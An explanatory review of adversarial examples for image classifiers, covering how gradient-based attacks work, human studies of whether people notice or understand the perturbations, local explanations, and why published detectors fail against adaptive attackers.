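# Adversarial examples: why they are hard to detect and explain, and what they had to do with the rise of local explanation methods

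## What are adversarial examples and local explanations?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though its true label stays the same. Researchers have made them for malware scanners and game-playing agents, but most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. An account of why a network mislabelled one altered picture is therefore a local explanation of an adversarial example.

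The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then shifted the numbers that encode the image up or down by 0.007, in a pattern calculated from the network itself. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two images look the same to a person. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so it was not simply detecting a faint gibbon laid over the panda. The change is about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, it leaves the 8-bit version of the picture unchanged.

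### Pixels, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so its list has 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. The network uses this list to compute a score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The percentages for the panda are softmax probabilities.

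When one pixel of an image becomes slightly brighter, some logits rise a little and others fall. The gradient of a logit has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes. For a small change δ to the whole image, the new logit is roughly the old one plus the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) gives the gradient for a network with a single hidden layer. For each hidden neuron, the formula multiplies the weight from the pixel to the neuron, the neuron's sensitivity at the current input, and the weight from the neuron to the output. It then adds up these products and multiplies the total by the sensitivity of the output. Deeper networks need more multiplications of the same kind, and software does them in one backward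 pass.

An attacker can use the gradient to work out how to change an input. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how an attacker would do this with a picture of an aeroplane, by finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

### Distances and budgets

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial example is then an image x′ with

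d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d is some measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The formula does not mention what a person would see in x′. It relies on the distance for that, on the assumption that everything within ε of a panda still shows a panda. The assumption fails when the budget is too generous. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can be right about that.

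Three distances are in common use. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. These distances can rank the same two changes very differently. For example, in an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of 0.84. The two changes are therefore almost the same size by L2, yet most people would notice the white dot and miss the faint overall shift. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance matches human judgements of similarity perfectly,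 and they leave the search for a better one to later work.

Budgets for photographs usually limit the L∞ distance, often to 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of about 3% of the range. Every value in the picture may change at once. Mądry and colleagues used this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The size of a budget has to be judged against the data it applies to, and for MNIST they allowed 0.3, nearly ten times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues had justified a similar figure by noting that a pixel in MNIST encodes little more than ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily after large shifts in grey.

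### How an attacker searches

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 possible values for each, so nobody can try every combination. Projected gradient descent, the standard search method, follows the gradient instead. It uses a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y falls. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

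xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Taking its sign keeps the direction of each entry but discards its size, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount α, whichever way raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The gradient changes as the image changes, so it has to be recomputed at each step. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture with a single step of size ε, which they called the fast gradient sign method.

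Taking more steps makes an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore depends on how strong the attack is. To see how much more a longer search might find, the researchers started 100,000 runs from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely scattered perturbations with nearly equal losses. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated points with much higher loss.

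The search described above is untargeted, meaning that it moves away from the correct label and accepts any wrong one. The formula behind the panda picture is also untargeted and does not specify "gibbon" as the result. A targeted attack chooses the wrong label in advance. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes one such method, based on Carlini and Wagner's work, that operates directly on the logits. The attacker subtracts the target class's logit from the highest logit among the other classes, then lowers the difference until the target leads by a chosen margin, while keeping the change to the image small. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

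The attacks described so far use the gradient, which requires access to the network's weights. An attacker with that access is called white-box, and one with only limited access is called black-box. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still classifies evasion attacks this way in its taxonomy. A black-box attacker can still send inputs to the target, collect the labels it returns, train a substitute model on them, and use the substitute's gradient to create adversarial images. These images often fool the target too, which is called transfer. OpenAI observed that a model is vulnerable to this attack even if it reveals only its top label and no probabilities.

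How well the attack works depends on the substitute. When seven-step attacks were run on a separately trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' resistant network, the resulting examples lowered the original's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the original was attacked directly. Adversarial examples made on a copy trained only on ordinary images had almost no effect on the resistant network, which still classified 86.0% of them correctly.

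### The discovery in 2013

Biggio and colleagues came to the subject from computer security, where spammers had long disguised telltale words to get past filters. Earlier studies of evasion had dealt with linear classifiers and a few related kinds, but Biggio's group wanted a method for any classifier with a gradient. Their published method already had the main parts of projected gradient descent, a step along the gradient followed by a projection back to the permitted distance. In a first demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7, although it looked only slightly like one.

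Their more serious test used malicious PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting keywords. Deleting an object can corrupt such a file, so the simulated attacker could only add objects. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier on just 100 samples did only slightly worse. Neural networks looked much safer because their output was so flat far from the boundary between classes that the gradient was close to zero and the attacker's search stalled. The search made progress again once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones.

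Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of how networks represent images. They reasoned that a network good at recognising objects in new photographs ought to tolerate changes too small to see. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see. In one figure, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after they were changed. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

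Random noise is much less effective at fooling a classifier than perturbations calculated to cause errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could barely read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Calculated perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

The researchers were most surprised that adversarial images transferred between networks. They had expected the exact form of a perturbation to depend on one training run, yet some of the same images also fooled networks with other architectures, and even networks trained on entirely different examples. Of the images made to fool one small MNIST network, an even smaller network misclassified 20.3%. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the images made to fool the smaller one. Random noise stronger than either set of perturbations caused no errors in these two networks,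 so even the lower rate needs an explanation.

### Explaining one prediction

The linear PDF classifier is a convenient first example of explanation because its gradient is simply its list of weights, which is the same for every file. The attack could therefore raise the count of the keyword with the most useful weight to its limit, then move on to the next most useful. The list of weights is a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. The weights also explain individual predictions. Multiplying a keyword's count in one file by its weight gives an attribution, a measure of how much that feature contributed to that prediction.

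A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, and a list covering every image would be too long to read. A local explanation explains a single prediction instead of the network as a whole. For images, it usually consists of an attribution for each pixel, which researchers display as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Methods compute these attributions differently. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around the input.

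A heat map that highlights the panda's face will seem sensible to most people, whether or not the network used the face. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Their example of an explanation that may be plausible without being faithful comes from a program trained on human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. The program may well learn to sound right, but nothing ensures that its justifications reflect what the model did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can persuade people even when the model's prediction is wrong, as it is for every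 successful adversarial example.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, and it needs a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, cites a simple test in which the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

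### Three questions about one picture

The altered panda raises three questions. The first is whether anyone manipulated the image. A detector might answer that correctly without explaining why the network labeled the image a gibbon. The second is why networks can be manipulated at all. A theory that answers this has to hold for every image and every class. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that many tiny changes add up in models that behave almost linearly. The third is why this particular picture got this label.

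An expert in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) took up that last question for another adversarial image of a panda, which a network had labelled a monkey. He compared the altered picture with the original, using a program that shows which neurons respond to an image. Neurons covering the panda's ear responded to the original, but a feature they depended on was missing for the altered one. He suspected that the network had failed to find the ear, and then looked in the same region for whatever had favoured "monkey". His account is plausible because a person can follow it, but its faithfulness rested on his conjecture.

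Even when a model's mechanism is fully known, its adversarial perturbations can be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of pixels. The most damaging perturbation follows exactly from the signs of the weights, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet they remark that a person looking at this perturbation cannot readily see what it has to do with 3s and 7s.

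## Can people notice the change or make sense of the error?

A person may not notice that an image has been altered, or may see the alteration but not understand why it produced a particular label. The panda picture presents both problems. Its perturbation is invisible at normal strength, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that people find no meaningful structure in it even under magnification. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, describe an attack that uses a small, colourful sticker to make networks label a banana "toaster". The sticker is easy to see and looks quite like a toaster. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, adversarial examples need not be imperceptible, though people often assume they are by definition.

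### Distance as a stand-in for visibility

Under a perturbation budget, a shift of eight steps in pixel value counts the same anywhere in a picture. But Elsayed and colleagues observed that a small shift can look larger in a dark area. The eye also resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a viewer can miss a pattern at the edge of a picture that would be obvious in the middle.

A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested how visible perturbations are at common budgets. Each of the 330 participants saw 50 pictures of birds, which were ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants did poorly at the two smallest budgets, but they recognised most of the images attacked at 4/255 as altered, and over 80% of those at 8/255, the usual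 budget for photographs. Someone glancing at a single picture without warning would probably notice less, because the participants knew they were looking for perturbations, had seen examples beforehand, and saw several versions of the same photograph.

Many researchers check visibility with a formula instead of asking people. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats a perturbation as invisible if two measures of image similarity pass a threshold. One measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the full range of pixel values with the root-mean-square change and must exceed 40 decibels. The attacks had a budget of 2/255, and any change within that budget scores at least 20 log₁₀(255/2), or about 42 decibels. The pictures were therefore certain to pass this part of the test, whether or not a person could see the change.

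Such formulas have matched human judgement poorly when researchers have compared the two. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studied six attacks that ignore pixel distance and instead recolour a photograph or partly redraw it with an image generator. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers would have called an attack imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for real photographs in the same experiment. When the researchers pooled eight automatic measures of image quality into one score, the attack that people had found most obvious scored best. Even the measure closest to human opinion rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings. All six attacks targeted a network trained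 to resist small perturbations, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have required cruder changes than an ordinary network would.

### Changes in plain view

An attacker does not always need to hide the change. An adversarial patch confines it to one region of the picture, where it may look like part of the scene or like damage. The LaVAN patch alters about 2% of the pixels, in a corner away from the main object, and can make a network label a subway train a "milk can". Among attacks that use physical objects, Zhou and Firestone mention a textured model of an orange that a network classifies as a power drill from several angles, and an attack by Eykholt and colleagues (2018) that changes how an autonomous vehicle interprets a street sign. Street signs collect stickers and scratches, so a driver who sees a few more has little reason to connect them with a mistake by the car.

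People's ability to spot a patch depends heavily on how the attacker made it. *IAP* (2025) introduced a new patch attack and tested it on 28 people with a background in machine learning, who compared attacked images with clean ones. They could pick either image as the attacked one, or say that both looked clean or both looked attacked. They correctly identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time with the new patches and 94.5% of the time with patches from an older method. The study was small and was run by the attack's own developers, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

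A person can also catch the error without noticing the change. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that under the usual definition, people judge only the input. Someone who sees the panda labeled "gibbon" knows at once that the label is wrong. Catching the error helps only if the person can act on it, and the driver of a car that has misclassified a sign may have to take over within moments. In harder tasks, a person may not recognize that the label is wrong. If a doctor has misread a scan, an attacker could alter it so that the model switches from the correct diagnosis to the doctor's mistaken one.

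Noticing an alteration does not explain the error either. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* claims that with perturbations of 8/255, even untrained operators can usually identify the cause of a model's failure, but its participants said only whether a picture looked perturbed. Seeing a perturbation may be enough to distrust the output, but it does not explain why the network chose a particular wrong species of bird.

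### Guessing the machine's label

To test whether people can make sense of a wrong label, researchers have often used pictures that show nothing recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015; posted online in 2014) made such pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies images and keeps those that a network labels most confidently. Some of the results are regular patterns of lines and shapes, and others look like television static. Networks labelled many of them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence, while Nguyen and colleagues considered some "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Unlike the panda, these "fooling images" do not start from a photograph and have no true label, so they are not adversarial examples as defined here, but they raise the same question of what the network responded to.

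Zhou and Firestone studied that question in eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. They told participants that a machine had looked at some pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers, and in all but one experiment they asked them to guess its answer. They used fooling images, altered digits, photographs with a LaVAN patch and textured 3D objects. In the first experiment, 98% of participants matched the network more often than chance, and 88% did so when there were 48 labels to choose from. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

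Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people who did better than chance, however slightly. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that method, blindfolded participants would show about 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people chose the network's label:

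| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images, against a random label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same images, against the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same images, with every label on offer | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static-like fooling images | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a LaVAN patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
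| Textured 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Every figure is above chance, and the result for 48 labels is almost five times chance. That result hardly changed, at 10.0%, when people said what they thought the picture showed instead of guessing the machine's answer. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the network on even half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that plainly looks like one. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

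Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour or outline to rule out the less likely labels. They tested this with ten of the images, including a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano". When the other three options were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other options were objects that might share the image's features, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. The images suggested a group of possible objects to people, but weren't enough for them to single out one. The network had chosen its labels with over 99% confidence from 1,000 options, which included the similar objects.

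Agreement also depends on which image represents a class. Nguyen's algorithm had produced several images for each label, and a network was equally confident about all the ones that Dujmović and colleagues compared. People did far better than chance on the images that a separate group had judged most like their labels, and worse than chance on those judged least like them. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images using a gradient search. Agreement on these was at chance overall, and was not reliably above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone had obtained 29% agreement on their static, but they mention that a small object is often visible in it on close inspection.

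Zhou and Firestone expected the limits of human eyesight to keep people from seeing a gibbon in the altered panda. They conjectured that an attack will tend to produce images resembling the target class if people can see the noise, the attack transfers widely, and the network recognises objects about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues later tested people on 20 visible patterns that ten networks labelled confidently and almost unanimously. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were close rivals. The ten networks included AlexNet, which is much less accurate than a person, so the result does not strictly refute the conjecture. It does show that visibility and transfer are not enough to make a pattern recognisable. The limits of eyesight also cannot be the whole explanation, since people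 could see these patterns.

All of these experiments required people to give an answer, even if they saw nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten class labels because, when little of the original image is left, a lucky guess would otherwise look the same as recognition. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) still requires an answer but records how people's answers spread over all ten digits. It uses artificial digits near the boundary between a network's classes and collects 123,000 answers from 246 people, about six for each image.

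### A slight pull towards the wrong label

Photographs with a perturbation spread over every pixel are closer to the panda example. People nearly always see the original object in them, so an experiment has to look for subtler effects of the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues did this by showing 38 people each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and making them choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit, and were visible on the screen. To make them more likely to transfer to people, the researchers optimised them against ten networks at once, with a layer added in front that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

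Noise of that size could cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so the experiment included a control with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the perturbation's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. The flipped version changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels given by two test networks, and people made more mistakes with the upright version than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups of images (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). This is better evidence than the extra mistakes that the perturbation carries meaning for people as well as networks, because degrading a picture would not in itself favour one wrong answer over the other.

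*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Its first experiment has the same number of participants in every condition as Elsayed's, and the teams overlap, so it is probably the same data and not an independent replication. The researchers also gave the cat-and-dog task to 50 new people with no time limit. Errors were still higher with the aligned perturbation, 13.5% against 8.9%, but the researchers concede that such a large perturbation may partly work by covering the details that tell a cat from a dog.

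Their later experiments avoided both the large perturbations and the short exposures. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one copy towards "cat", for instance, and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies might show an omelette, so the original object could not decide the answer, and any preference had to come from the perturbations. In other rounds people picked the copy that looked more like a truck, and their choices shifted accordingly, which rules out a habit of picking the sharper or more distorted copy.

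Across budgets from 2 to 16 steps, people chose the copy that the networks would have chosen roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The preference grew with the budget and was reliable even at two steps, where people chose that copy on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to statistical regularities in natural images that affect both people and networks, an idea similar to the theory that networks rely on non-robust features.

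In a further experiment with 396 people, perturbations made with self-attention networks looked more like the target class than those made with convolutional networks. Self-attention networks relate distant parts of an image to one another, while convolutional networks build up from local filters. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed features of the target class in attacks designed to work from many viewpoints. For example, a picture of a cat altered to pass for a computer acquired computer-like features.

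Perturbations can therefore carry a little meaning for people, and in a patch or a patterned image that meaning may be obvious. When an attack makes only small changes to an ordinary photograph, researchers can detect the meaning only by having hundreds of people choose between near-identical copies. A preference of 52 to 48 is reliable as an average, but it barely helps someone looking at one mislabelled picture understand the error.

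## Why do automatic detectors fail against attackers who know about them?

A detector is a program, or an extra output of the classifier, that flags or rejects manipulated inputs. People often miss a small perturbation, but a program that reads the exact pixel values might find it. Many researchers thought detection would be easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to find something wrong with the picture of the altered panda, without recognizing it as a panda.

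By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, but most did not work. Detection then became popular because it seemed to avoid the problem of labelling these images correctly, provided that they differ statistically from natural ones. If computing a perturbation leaves a trace that natural images lack, a system can reject every image with that trace and pass the rest to an ordinary classifier.

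Evaluating a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of attacked images it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of natural images it flags by mistake. Detectors with the same accuracy can have very different rates. On equal numbers of natural and attacked images, a detector with 60% accuracy might flag 20% of the attacked images and none of the natural ones, or it might flag all of the attacked images and 80% of the natural ones.

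### How detectors work

The most direct method is to train a second classifier on natural and attacked images. Grosse and colleagues (2017) gave the network an extra class for adversarial examples, so a digit classifier would have eleven outputs instead of ten. Gong and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network to sort images into natural and adversarial. Metzen and colleagues (2017) also used a separate network, but fed it the activations of the classifier's inner layers (the numbers its neurons produce) instead of the pixels.

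Other detectors compare an image's statistics with those of natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. The last patterns contributed very little to natural digits but more to adversarial ones. Li and Li (2016) applied the same analysis to a network's activations and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject the image. Feinman and colleagues (2017) measured how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label. If a network classified a picture as a truck but its activations were unlike those of any truck in the training set, the detector would flag it.

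A detector can also disturb the input or the network and check whether the output changes, because a natural image should keep its label under a mild disturbance, while a finely calculated perturbation may stop working. Li and Li blurred the image by averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels. Feinman and colleagues ran the network repeatedly on the same image with randomly chosen neurons switched off each time, a technique called dropout. They added up the variance of each class's probability over the runs and flagged the image if the total was too high.

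### Ten detectors and three attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all those above. They considered three attackers: one who does not know there is a detector; one who knows everything about it, including its trained parameters; and one who knows its design and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. An attacker who knows about a detector looks for an altered image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

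Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. The developers had often tested their detectors only against weak attacks, such as the single-step method behind the panda picture. Metzen's detector caught 99% of such attacks, but against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. The chain of classifiers wrongly rejected 92% of natural MNIST digits and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 photographs. Grosse's group had also proposed a statistical test for whether a whole batch of images is natural or adversarial, but it could not tell the two apart even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

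Detectors that worked on MNIST often failed on CIFAR-10. Grosse's and Gong's second classifiers both caught about 98% of the digits altered by an attacker unaware of them, but on CIFAR-10 they could catch 70% only by wrongly flagging 40% of natural images. Their developers had not claimed that the methods worked on CIFAR-10. Feinman's comparison of activations also worked on digits, but 80% of the time on CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial version of a photograph as more typical of its class than the original.

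A detector that uses principal component analysis can succeed on MNIST because of a quirk of the dataset. Almost every MNIST digit has a pure black border, and the last principal components consist mostly of border pixels. The final 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Ordinary attacks leave faint grey in the border, which made them detectable. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the same analysis found no detectable difference between the natural and adversarial images in that dataset.

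The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five provided no extra protection, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple data. A useful measure of what a detector costs the attacker is the average L2 distance between the original image and the nearest successful adversarial example:

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
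| Separate network on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network on activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training activations | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Randomly switched-off neurons | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Blurring did not increase the distance. The distances for photographs are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.227 over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of about one step out of 255. Switching off neurons at random was the most effective defence on CIFAR-10, but it raised the distance only about fivefold to 1.1, which is still a typical change of just five steps or so. Carlini and Wagner considered all the evasive CIFAR-10 images indistinguishable from the originals, though they judged this from the pictures and did not test viewers. On MNIST, the two largest distances in the table were nearly large enough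 for people to notice.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. For the method with an extra class, the researchers split the MNIST training data in half, trained a protected network on each half, and attacked one network with adversarial images made using the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the protection, which raised the average distance between the original and altered images only from 5.1 to 5.3.

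A defence can also look good because its developers compare it with a weak network. Bhagoji and colleagues (2017) kept only the first principal components of each digit because they thought attacks depended on the later ones. With 25 components, their network was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784. But the network's design was weak to begin with, and almost any undefended standard convolutional network was harder to fool than the protected version.

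### Testing against an adaptive attacker

Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had found an intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural images. Detectors had learned to recognize traces of particular attacks or quirks of the data. An attack that wasn't designed to evade a detector could leave avoidable traces, so catching it was weak evidence that all adversarial examples must have them.

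The two researchers therefore argued that the developer of a defence has to show that it withstands an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and takes it into account. They also asked developers to use strong multi-step attacks, test on more than MNIST, and report both error rates, including at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. They wanted developers to publish their code, since the developers of seven of the ten detectors had not, even after the researchers contacted them.

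A detector that withstands an adaptive attack can still be insecure. The dropout detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, but their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, they would have reported a partial success for the defence when the attack was just weak.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

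Breaking ten detectors does not show that the next one will fail. Tramèr (2022) proved a link between the robustness of any detector and that of a classifier that never rejects an input, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

In his definition, a detector labels each input or rejects it. It is robust on a natural input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered input within ε of x. Requiring it to label x itself rules out a detector that rejects everything. Let α be the share of natural inputs that the detector mislabels or rejects, and β the share on which it is not robust at ε. The theorem states that anyone with this detector can build a classifier that never rejects, mislabels at most a share α of natural inputs, and is not robust at distance ε/2 on at most a share β.

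The classifier works as follows on an input x̂, which may be an altered version of x:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′. If there is none, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on x at distance ε and that x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to have something to find, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input instead, but any x′ that it finds satisfies the triangle inequality:

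d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of x, and the detector never accepts an input that close to x under a wrong label. The label of x′ is therefore correct, and the classifier returns it without using x. The classifier can fail at ε/2 only on images where the detector fails at ε, which gives the bound β. On natural inputs it repeats every label the detector gives, so its error there is at most α.

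Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can handle errors caused by noise. Suppose someone sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid message and can tell there was an error. The receiver corrects it by picking the nearest valid message, which works for one flipped bit but not for two, because two flips can turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111. In the theorem, the natural image corresponds to the valid message, the perturbation to the noise, and the search for a nearby accepted image to the correction.

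Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If an altered image at distance ε gets past this detector with a wrong label, every point within ε/2 of it has the same wrong label. One of those points is halfway to the original image and so within ε/2 of it, which contradicts the classifier's robustness. The detector also rejects natural images near a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on natural images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

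The option to reject therefore gains at most a doubling of the perturbation budget, if computing time does not matter.

### What published detectors were claiming

Tramèr illustrates the result with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. One developer announces a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against L∞ perturbations of 4/255. Another announces a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, counting an altered image as a success if the system rejects it or labels it correctly. Researchers would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data had reached only about 79% at 4/255 by 2021. The second claim implies the first, although it sounds more modest because detection is supposed to be easier. Half of 8/255 is 4/255, so by the theorem the detector could be turned into a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

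He then applied the same reasoning to 14 published detectors. Many of them reported only the two error rates, so he estimated a lower bound on the robust accuracy they claimed:

1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + error on natural images).

The false negative rate is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. The sum may count one image twice, so the real claims could be even stronger. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. These are some of the claims, with the best classifier at half the budget:

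| Data | Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
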